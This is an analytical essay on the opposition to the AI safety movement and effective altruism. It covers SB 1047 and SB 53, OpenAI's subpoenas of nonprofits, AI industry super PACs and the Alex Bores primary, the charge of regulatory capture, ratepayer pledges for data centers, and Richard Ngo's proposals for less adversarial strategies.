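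Another group of opponents wanted to protect open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and modify. Because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, a law that makes developers responsible for later misuse, or requires them to be able to shut a model down, could end open releases. This worried university researchers who could not afford to train large models themselves, as well as companies with money at stake. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft had embraced open models by 2026. Some American companies were using Chinese open models to save money and avoid depending on labs that might later compete with them.

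Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 turned more investors against the movement. Four directors of the company's nonprofit board removed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism. Almost all employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Investors who had ignored a fellowship program in Washington could now see that people connected with the movement had nearly destroyed a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

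### The fight over SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 gave these opponents something specific to defeat. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and the youth advocacy group Encode. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model helped cause a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that did $500 million in damage.

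Hardly any startup could afford to train such a model, but Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, another startup investor, opposed the bill in the name of "little tech." They argued that startups build their products on large open models, which Meta and others might stop releasing if the bill passed. Meta, Google, OpenAI, the prominent Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and eight California Democrats in Congress also objected.

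Some of the opponents' claims were misleading. Investors warned startup founders that they could go to jail, which the Brookings Institution called a misrepresentation. An early version of the bill did require developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but Wiener removed the perjury provision in August. Opponents had better grounds for questioning the motives of Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. Hendrycks gave up his shares that summer.

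The bill had powerful supporters as well, including Elon Musk. Anthropic asked for changes that reduced the state's power to act before harm had occurred, and got many of them. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out expensive models even though smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

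No one can tell how much the campaign influenced Newsom, who had his own reasons to worry about an industry that pays a great deal of tax in California. A year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, which made the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It left out the earlier bill's liability for catastrophes and mandatory audits, and it met milder opposition.

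### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025, while OpenAI was trying to restructure itself and California was considering SB 53, the company subpoenaed documents from several of its nonprofit critics as part of the lawsuit Musk had brought against it. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had found it suspicious that several organizations opposed its restructuring after Musk sued. Encode, for example, had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding these groups and whether they were coordinating.

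TechCrunch also cited an NBC News report that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and six other nonprofits, asking about their communications with Musk and with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Both men were competitors who had tried to stop the restructuring, so OpenAI had some reason to look for a connection. But it also asked Encode about its work on SB 53, which had no obvious bearing on Musk's lawsuit. A small nonprofit has to pay lawyers to answer a subpoena even if it has nothing to hide, and other groups may hesitate to criticize a company that sends them.

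### Super PACs and the Alex Bores race

The campaign moved into elections in August 2025, when investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future with about $100 million. The network sought light regulation and a national AI law that would override state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, also donated.

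The campaign followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. As Sledge (2026) describes it in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an industry collects a huge sum, spends some of it to punish a few candidates who support regulation, and rewards friendly candidates in both parties. Politicians who see a colleague lose may then drop the subject, even if the industry spends nothing on their races.

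Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI developers. Bores was running for Congress in a Manhattan district where the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat. The network spent more than $8.1 million against him. Some of its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which Lonsdale had helped found. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Bores had quit because of concerns about the company's work on immigration enforcement.

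A rival network called Public First, which supports stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to help Bores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money go to elections. Such a gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because covering a group's other costs frees other donors' money for them. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to support Bores.

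Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026. With 85% of the votes counted, he had 35% and Micah Lasher had 39%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Bores said in his concession speech that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example." But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and the popular retiring congressman had chosen him as his successor. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that the attacks had made Bores nationally famous.

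The result suggests that neither side could buy the outcome it wanted. Leading the Future defeated one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner supported it too. Public First outspent its opponent by nearly two to one and still lost. Across all races up to that point, the side favoring safety rules had outspent the side favoring lighter rules by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to a count that Fortune (2026) reports.

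Leading the Future became more cautious after the primary. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most the network spent on one of those races was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Her Democratic opponent had called her "Data Center Darline." Most of the Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost, but *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) shows that it was a bad year for Republicans generally. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

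### September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development and government oversight. Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk supported the general idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, writes that the four largest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. AI agents had recently been involved in several hacking incidents, and newer models had alarmed some of the people building them.

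The administration and its allies responded at once. On Sunday David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former chief AI adviser, who still advised him, told the labs to slow down if they wanted to and to stop asking for anything in return. Sacks argued that companies should be liable for harm their products cause but should not need government approval to release them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). On Monday stock markets fell, and Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax."

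Officials then blamed effective altruism. The Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on social media. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who had defended the measures against Anthropic that spring, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*) and told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic."

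Effective altruism was an odd explanation for what had just happened. Two EA-linked directors had helped to dismiss Altman in 2023, and his company's president was paying for a campaign against AI safety laws. Musk was no effective altruist either. Only Anthropic had close ties to the movement, and neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, identifies as an effective altruist. But the label had political advantages. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of effective altruists leaned left, about three quarters were white, and most were young, male and highly educated. Politicians can present such people as an out-of-touch elite much more easily than they can present the heads of four competing companies that way.

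The administration continued to deal with the labs despite the attacks. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary agreement at the White House to police themselves, which gave them no protection from competitors who declined to do the same.

### The charge of regulatory capture

On November 30, Amodei asked for binding rules. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) summarizes his plan, which would require risk assessments, independent audits and evaluators stationed inside the labs. A lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or a release. Sacks called this obvious "regulatory capture," meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to restrain. He wrote that large labs could absorb the fixed costs but companies making small custom models could not.

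If audits and paperwork were a fixed cost of $10 million a year for every developer, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of it on compliance, while a startup with $20 million would spend half. The startup might close, leaving the lab with one fewer competitor. But the startup would pay nothing if the law exempted it, as SB 1047 would have exempted most small developers. Whether Sacks's charge is fair therefore depends on where a law sets the threshold for exemption and whether it covers people who modify someone else's model. VandeHei and Allen add that small models can be dangerous too, especially if users can remove their safeguards, so a generous exemption could leave dangerous models unregulated.

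Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have also argued that a slowdown negotiated by the leading labs would preserve their lead. But the waiting period in Amodei's plan could narrow it. A lab whose newest model is its best research tool would lose two or three months of that advantage, and competitors with older models could use the time to catch up. The effect would depend largely on whether Chinese developers also had to wait.

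The labs' positions have changed. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners." By November 2026 Anthropic was one of the likely winners, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to be able to block a release. Clark's colleagues could reply that the models had become far more dangerous since then. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by six weeks and postponed some releases. A company trying only to hold back its competitors would have little reason to do that, although outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic.

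In September, the investor Gavin Baker gave perhaps the fairest version of the charge. He thought Amodei was surely sincere, and that the proposals would also be good for Anthropic's business. Historians had the same difficulty separating sincerity from self-interest when they studied the meat packers who accepted federal inspection. A rule can help a company that wants it for honest reasons, so legislators have to judge the rule by its effects.

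Sacks's motives are open to the same question. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, points to his extensive investments in AI. He also made the accusation long before the November plan existed. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Andreessen had said much the same in 2023, so the details of Amodei's proposal can't have been the main reason for the accusation.

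### What the critics can prove

The critics are right that the movement depends heavily on one funder. Coefficient Giving has funded many of the leading research groups, think tanks and fellowships. A group that disagrees with Coefficient's staff can look for other donors, but few are as large. The staff placements and the grants to think tanks whose experts advised Congress are also documented.

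The movement's ties to Anthropic are equally well documented. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. In 2023 an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board, and Holden Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, was married to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky later joined the company. Olson adds that many safety research groups employ former lab staff and accept free use of the labs' models. This weakens them as referees. When Anthropic suggested METR as an outside evaluator, skeptics in the industry objected that the two organizations had too many financial and personal ties.

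Some of the funding was hard for outsiders to see. A senator's constituents would not have known from a fellow's title that Horizon paid the salary, or that Open Philanthropy had funded Horizon. David Skaggs, former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide the connection. On the EA Forum in May 2026, Marcus Abramovitch complained that some people in the community keep their donors secret and avoid publicly associating with EA, leaving others to bear the damage to EA's reputation.

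The AI safety movement's opponents were no more open about their money. The Intercept found that Leading the Future, a super PAC, had passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

The critics' claims about motive are much weaker. The Politico article contains no evidence that a fellow wrote a law on a funder's instructions, and the senators' offices said their own staff supervised the fellows. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into his philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller companies. Many experts disputed that, but Open Philanthropy could be wrong about who would benefit without having schemed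 to benefit.

Researchers in the movement were writing about the danger of extinction years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so the claim that the labs invented this fear to sell their products fits the history badly. Financial interests could still affect the movement's judgment now. In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, abrahamrowe (2026), a longtime member of the EA community, described hearing daily about the money that would soon come from Anthropic's staff and feeling tempted by well-paid jobs close to power. A movement that expects to be funded by donated Anthropic shares will find it harder to call for measures that would make the shares worthless.

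### Did the movement create its own enemies?

During a disagreement in the comments on that post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that the movement's enemies probably existed because of its "previous undemocratic power-seeking actions." He later regretted the word "undemocratic" but kept the claim, which closely resembles Ngo's. Shah did not think the opponents were acting in good faith, but he thought there must be some reason they had singled out effective altruists.

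Another commenter, Mike Levine, answered that EA's opponents attacked it because they thought doing so would help them win, and that they would have done so even if EA had never sought influence. As an example of their methods, he said they had used Lonsdale's money to accuse Bores of being too close to Palantir. He thought the movement's pursuit of power had at most "activated and organized opposition that was always latently there," since companies had always had commercial reasons to resist oversight. He argued that saying the movement started the conflict assumes an unregulated industry is the natural state of affairs.

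The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If the pursuit of power provoked the opposition | If commercial opposition already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Opponents organize as the movement gains influence, whatever it proposes | Opponents organize when a proposal would cost them money |
| Targets | The movement meets more resistance than weaker groups with equally costly demands | Anyone who threatens profits meets resistance |
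| Opponents | People with nothing to lose financially take part | Investors and companies supply most of the money |
| Public opinion | People turn against the movement as they learn about its influence | People may go on agreeing with the movement |

The Palantir advertisements, Levine's own example, don't help decide between these explanations, because someone truly provoked by the movement's power might also use whatever argument won votes.

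The timing mostly supports Levine's account. Open Philanthropy began funding its Washington network years before anyone spent heavily to oppose it, and the large campaigns came after particular proposals. Investors organized against SB 1047 while it was moving through the legislature. Leading the Future appeared in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act and several weeks after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have discouraged states from regulating AI.

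Ngo's supporters can point to a 2022 congressional race in Oregon. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, then EA's most famous donor, spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked on AI policy. Flynn lost badly. So the movement had used this kind of political spending three years before Leading the Future did. But Leading the Future's later funders did not respond at the time, when few of them had a large AI business to protect.

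Fairshake is stronger evidence that the opposition was ready in advance. Its main donors included Andreessen Horowitz, and it spent heavily against critics of cryptocurrency such as Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown had no connection with AI safety, and no movement like EA was trying to gain control of cryptocurrency. The same investors used the same methods to fight regulation of another industry. An observer in 2024 could therefore have named the people most likely to pay for a campaign against AI regulation, which answers a possible objection to Levine's theory, that anyone can claim after the fact that an opposition was latent.

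Shah asked why the industry's allies attacked effective altruists rather than the people who work on AI ethics. Shah also asked why SB 1047 was so controversial when bills that would have burdened small companies far more attracted little discussion.

Olson's theory of collective action offers an answer to the second question. SB 1047 would have placed its costs on a few very rich companies, which could easily organize. Colorado's May 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems covered far more businesses but caused much less national controversy. Each business had less at stake, and many probably didn't know that the law applied to them. Opposition grew once they found out, even though effective altruists had little to do with the law. Business groups persuaded the legislature to delay it in 2025, and Trump criticized it in an executive order that December.

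Companies have also fought other critics of AI. In 2025 industry groups campaigned against a California bill, sponsored mainly by the family advocacy group Common Sense Media, to keep some companion chatbots away from children. Newsom vetoed the bill. On the EA Forum, Ben West suggested that people in AI ethics had been attacked too, citing the administration's order against "woke" AI. Shah replied that the order was aimed at diversity programs and affected AI ethics only incidentally. The order's text partly supports him, but Andreessen's manifesto had listed tech ethics and existential risk together as enemies.

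Even so, in September 2026 the Pentagon named effective altruism, not Common Sense Media. Several commenters suggested reasons that fall between the two theories. Cullen said that a powerful and well-coordinated movement is more threatening. Tobias Häberli thought that policymakers had been more receptive to EA's ideas, and that opponents would attack any group whose ideas were catching on, even if it had gained its influence openly. In both explanations, the movement's power is part of the cause, but only because it made a costly law more likely to pass.

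Ngo's theory best explains opponents who had no money at stake, such as Raji and Venkatasubramanian. They objected to a small, rich group deciding which dangers Congress would hear about, almost exactly as the theory would predict. Their complaint that licensing would entrench the largest labs later became Sacks's main argument, though they agreed with him about little else. But people with commercial interests did far more to mobilize opposition. The investors raised $100 million, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian gave interviews and wrote papers.

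The polls give little sign that ordinary people turned against the movement. In a Politico poll from September 2026, 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, so calling the danger a hoax had not persuaded most people. Nolan and Forlini write that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks on EA began, but they give no earlier result for the same question. Without one, the poll can't show whether the attacks increased concern, reduced it slightly or had no effect. The attacks might have worked better among Republicans, which a national total would hide.

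The opposition came from investors, executives, officials and academics who followed AI policy closely. Most Americans could not have been reacting to the movement's power, because they had never heard of it. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to effective altruism (EA), estimated in 2022 that fewer than 3% of American adults knew what EA was.

Linch, another commenter, compared the movement to a politician with scandals. The opposing party attacks the scandals, but it would want to win the election even without them. Shah objected that an election is a contest from the start, whereas nobody had been fighting the movement before it sought influence. His objection is less convincing because the investors who paid for Fairshake had already been fighting regulation, though not AI safety advocates.

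Levine therefore better explains why the industry organized and who paid, while the movement's conduct better explains what its opponents could say. Opponents could have campaigned against SB 1047 even if the movement had been poor and scattered, as long as the bill still had a chance of passing. But what they wrote about billionaires' staff in the Senate, secret memos and a chief executive's brother-in-law would not have been credible if none of these had existed.

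## Ways to seek influence that provoke less opposition

Labs and safety groups can't do much about opposition from an investor who will lose money if a law passes. But they can remove some other reasons for opposition by raising money more openly, including others in decisions, accepting limits on what they do, and paying the people they harm. Most of these steps have drawbacks, which explains why organizations avoid them.

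### Disclosing funders and interests

An organization that names its donors leaves its critics less to discover. When Senator Kenyon learned who was paying the government's farm agents in 1914, the secrecy made the arrangement look worse, as it did for Horizon's fellowships in 2023. A safety group could name the funder next to a fellow's job title, list its large donors, and disclose which staff own shares in AI labs. Hafenbrädl's experiment gives some support for disclosure, since participants did not judge the volunteer who admitted his selfish motive more harshly for choosing a homeless shelter.

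Disclosing donors makes persuasion harder, at least in the short run. In a 2013 experiment, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an advertisement attacking a candidate. People who also learned about the ad's donors supported the candidate more than those who didn't. A group that hides its donors may therefore win more votes, as long as nobody finds out.

Donors can also have good reasons to want privacy. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, because members had lost jobs and faced violence after their names became public. Donors to AI safety groups face much milder risks, but OpenAI's subpoenas and the administration's threats against George Soros give them some reason to worry.

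Telling people about a conflict of interest may not help them judge the advice they get. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When the experimenters revealed this, those advisers exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. A lab that has disclosed its interest in a law might similarly feel free to push harder for it.

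Openness also won't satisfy people who object to the power itself. Deborah Raji would presumably still have objected to a few rich donors choosing which dangers Congress heard about, even if Horizon had prominently disclosed its funder.

### Members in place of insiders

An organization with a thousand members in a legislator's district is harder for the legislator to ignore than a think tank, and harder for opponents to describe as a billionaire's network. Pauline Sabin's organization of a million women gave both advantages to the campaign against Prohibition, which a few dozen rich men had been paying for.

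Some people in AI safety have come to regret relying on insiders. Transformer describes a survey of 17 prominent experts, who most often named overly theoretical arguments and insularity as the field's big mistakes. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told the magazine that AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with constituencies with their own power.

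Few people have joined protests about extinction so far. A march to Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that PauseAI's largest protest, in London that February, drew about 300. It also describes a randomized trial in which the Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction came last, with a score of 14 out of 100.

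A large membership would therefore probably form around concerns about jobs, children or electricity bills. This worries Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, who told Transformer that such a movement might stop campaigning on extinction risk. The demands that attract many supporters, such as a freeze on data centers, don't necessarily make good safety policy. Leicht thinks the field's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

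Relying on expert credibility also has weaknesses. A reader of one of Leicht's essays compared AI safety to the debate over banning nuclear tests in the 1950s and early 1960s. Scientists who supported a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, disputed their claims. The public came to see both sides as less objective. The United States signed a partial ban in 1963, and President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave much of the credit to outside campaigners, among them Women Strike for Peace, whose members feared radioactive fallout in their children's milk.

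Leaders who recruit members also lose some control. Members who can elect the board may reject a compromise that staff think is the best available. If members can't elect the board, critics will say the membership is only for show.

### Accepting outside control

The United States was far stronger than any of its allies in 1945, but they joined it rather than opposing it. Walt argues that they feared the Soviet Union more. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that the United States had also made its power easier to accept by limiting it. NATO, the United Nations and other institutions gave weaker governments a regular say in American decisions. In return, those governments accepted American leadership, which the United States could hope to keep even after its advantage shrank. Ikenberry thought democracies were better at making such bargains because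 foreigners can see how they reach decisions and can lobby the people involved.

To prevent opposition, a lab's self-restraint has to reduce the loss that potential opponents expect to less than the cost of a campaign. Suppose a company believes there is a 20% chance that a powerful lab will treat it unfairly, at a cost of $500 million, and that a $60 million campaign would certainly prevent this. The expected loss is $100 million, so the company pays for the campaign. If the lab accepts a rule that halves the risk, the expected loss falls to $50 million and the company doesn't campaign. But if the company thinks the lab is as likely to drop the rule as to keep it, the risk is 15% and the expected loss is $75 million, so it still campaigns.

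Ikenberry's critics, including Randall Schweller in a 2001 review, doubt that rules can constrain a state strong enough to have written them. The United States rejected a World Court judgment in favor of Nicaragua in 1986 and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval, but its allies did not form a coalition against it either time. Ikenberry can attribute this to the strength of the institutions, but Levy and Thompson would expect the same result because, in their account, great powers rarely ally against a leading sea power.

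An organization's limits on itself are more believable if somebody outside it can enforce them. OpenAI's restructuring is a small test of this. It removed the cap on investors' returns but formally kept the nonprofit's control, which two attorneys general had the power to defend.

For the same reason, opponents can use a limit against the organization that adopts it, as they did with OpenAI's charitable form. Offering limits also doesn't guarantee acceptance. Rockefeller made large concessions over his foundation, and Congress still didn't pass his bill.

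### Paying the people who bear the costs

Labs can also reduce opposition by paying for the harm they do. Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* describes two ways a data center can raise other people's bills. The utility may have to build new lines and substations, and the extra demand can push up the price of power. A utility can charge the data center for this construction, but someone has to estimate the effect on prices.

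SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic vows to protect consumers from rising electricity costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in February to pay for connecting its data centers to the grid. Where it couldn't add enough new power, it would "estimate and cover" the price increases. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic promises to pay for electricity price increases*, Microsoft and OpenAI had already made similar promises.

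In March, OpenAI, xAI and five of the largest technology companies joined the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge. According to TechInformed, they promised to build or buy new power generation, pay for the equipment that delivers it, and pay agreed rates whether or not they used the electricity. The White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026) quotes Senator Jon Husted as saying the pledge "solves the problem the people were worried about."

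The polls showed no sign that the pledge had reduced opposition to local data centers, which kept rising into the summer. In July Trump expanded the pledge to 23 governors and at least 187 companies. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, write that the original version had done little to comfort voters. Opposition might have risen even faster without the pledge, and many voters may never have heard of it.

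The pledge was also easy to doubt. The Next Web's *Trump’s data centre power pledge draws scepticism from energy experts* notes that it has no penalties, and Inside Climate News reports that a company can leave at any time. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that technology companies were signing the pledge while opposing state laws that would have made them keep it. Like other good works that companies advertise, the pledge gave critics a standard to hold the companies to.

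Regulators have begun to impose binding rules of this kind. On November 16, North Carolina's Utilities Commission required large data centers served by Duke Energy to cover the cost of the infrastructure built for them and pay a premium for power, even if they use less than they said they would. A data center that leaves before customers have finished paying for a power plant will owe a further charge. WSOC TV's *Data centers help ease Duke Energy’s rate increase on residential customers* (2026) partly credits these rules for holding the residential rate increase to 9.5% over two years, half of what Duke had requested. Bills will still go up by about $11 a month, and the rules don't cover the extra fuel that new plants burn.

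Congress has moved more slowly. The House passed a bill on September 16 to limit the data center costs shifted to other customers. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, cites analysts who thought the Senate was unlikely to pass it before the midterms and expected it mostly to reinforce what states were already doing.

Even identifying everyone who should be compensated is hard. In the regional market that includes northern Illinois, power suppliers sell a promise to have capacity available in future years. The price of that promise rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–2025 to $329.17 for 2026–2027, and the market's independent monitor mainly blamed data centers. Sherman (2026) warns in *Data centers and your electric bills* that keeping a data center out of one town won't protect its residents from higher bills, because customers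 across many states share these costs.

Olson's theory implies that the cheapest way to reduce opposition can leave most of the harm uncompensated. For example, if a data center added $1 a month to the bills of five million households, they would pay an extra $60 million a year in total. For $10 million a year, its owner could give $2,000 annually to each of the 5,000 households in the nearest town. This would probably satisfy some of the people most likely to organize, but households elsewhere would still pay the higher bills.

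Money can also make people less willing to accept a project. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss area that the government was considering for a nuclear waste site. About 51% said they would accept the site, but only 25% said so when offered compensation. Many had seen hosting it as a civic duty, and the offer made it seem like a business deal. Few people feel a duty to host a company's data center, so the effect there may be weaker.

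### Moderates and radicals

Most movements include people who want to go further than the rest. Sociologists call them a radical flank, and disagree about whether they make moderates look reasonable or discredit the whole movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about one activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group that was the same for everyone.

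The first experiment, with 1,116 participants, was about animal rights. In its radical version, activists doused meat trucks with animal blood, and some advocated violence. The second, with 1,656 participants, was about the climate. In its radical version, activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Attitude to the moderate group | After reading about peaceful activists | After reading about radical tactics |
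|---|---|---|
| Support, animal rights (7-point scale) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support, climate (100-point scale) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act, climate (100-point scale) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates, and the effect did not depend on participants' political party. About 54% of the time, a random person who had read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than a random person who had read about peaceful ones. The group that used radical tactics lost much more support than the moderates gained. In the first experiment, support for that group was 2.99 when it used radical tactics and 3.94 when it was peaceful.

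Radical aims made no clear difference to support for the moderates. Some people in AI safety hope that a group demanding a ban on superintelligence will make a group asking for audits look sensible. These experiments suggest that demanding a ban won't help the moderate group much if both groups are peaceful.

Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues admit may have exaggerated the contrast. Outside an experiment, opponents can also try to persuade people that the two groups are the same. Officials did something like this in September 2026, when they blamed effective altruism for the views of competing labs.

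Later research is mixed. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran similar experiments on protests about university catering in Britain and fracking in the United States. A radical flank increased support for moderates in the catering experiment and reduced support for the radicals in the fracking experiment. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) studied a British group known for blocking roads and found that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against net zero policies. The group's effects on support for the climate movement and on state repression were less clear.

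None of this justifies violence, which injures people and can bring police attention and new laws, effects that surveys of attitudes don't measure. Moderate groups can benefit from being clearly separate from radical ones, with their own leaders, budgets and names, and from condemning attacks immediately, as PauseAI did after the attack on Altman's home. But they lose some of their most energetic volunteers by separating, and the separation may not convince outsiders.

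### Ngo's advice

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo recommends three changes. The first is to put more weight on legitimacy, by which he means informing the public and designing ways to prevent AI from concentrating power. Others are less likely to see such work as an attempt to take control.

Second, Ngo recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He expects the risks to become more obvious as the technology improves, so a competent official who is unconcerned today will probably respond well later, while a worried but incompetent one may not.

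Ngo later added that people who feel they must "ensure" a good outcome will want to control anyone who could spoil their plan. He thought this third point might be the most important in practice. He thinks everyone, except perhaps the president of the United States, should avoid this attitude and instead make contributions that will help if the rest of the world cooperates.

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, a talk to effective altruists, Ngo (2025) extended the argument. He said the movement needed original ideas in its early years, and then a few big successes. A failed startup costs its investors a limited amount, so taking many risks makes sense. But a movement that shapes national policy can do enormous harm, and politics has few clear rules that show when it is going wrong. Ngo therefore wants people who do the right things for the right reasons, rather than out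 of guilt or a feeling that everything depends on them.

His main cautionary example was environmentalism, which he accused of making climate change worse by blocking nuclear power. One commenter replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change, and that environmentalists needed to weigh costs and benefits more, not less. Another said that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, since it matters which virtues they have.

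The talk also divided people who worry about AI into two camps. Some fear anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and want central control. Others fear that a few officials or companies will control everyone else, and want AI to stay decentralized. Ngo thought both had a point and that the two sides could become as hostile as Democrats and Republicans. He suggested borrowing from the US Constitution, which was designed to prevent both anarchy and tyranny. He thought an agency that can simply approve or forbid a model would not be enough, because neither side could trust it if the other controlled it.

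This is the most practical part of Ngo's talk, though he admitted he had no detailed design. A law could, for example, let one body order a pause, require a court to be able to review it within days, and end the power to order pauses after three years unless Congress renewed it. Such checks would slow action under the law, which is a drawback if a dangerous model can spread in hours.

### Polarization, weak laws and time

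The later reviewer who gave Ngo's essay a score of zero thought none of this would prevent polarization. In the reviewer's view, American voters have sorted themselves so thoroughly into two camps that any prominent issue will divide them, unless the country changes how it votes. Advocates therefore can't become prominent enough to get laws passed without making enemies of one party.

Climate change is a good example of an issue that polarized as it became prominent. In the late 1990s, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to tell Gallup that global warming had begun, but by 2008 the gap was more than 30 points. AI has not polarized in the same way so far. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach in a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. The institute wants stronger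 rules, and voters may still divide once party leaders do. But local data centers were a prominent issue throughout 2026, and most Republicans and most Democrats in Annenberg's survey still opposed them. Prominence seems to polarize some issues more slowly than others.

A second objection is that a law nobody opposes probably won't do much. SB 53 met milder opposition than SB 1047, but it was also weaker. Advocates who think mandatory audits and liability are necessary should expect a fight, and Ngo agrees that avoiding a backlash can be worse than enduring it. One commenter on his talk argued that the movement may have to restrict open models or centralize AI development for humanity to survive, and should be ready to win the resulting power struggles.

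I think this objection is strong against weakening a bill to please its opponents, but much weaker against disclosure and membership. For example, a group can publish its donors and still ask for a very strict law.

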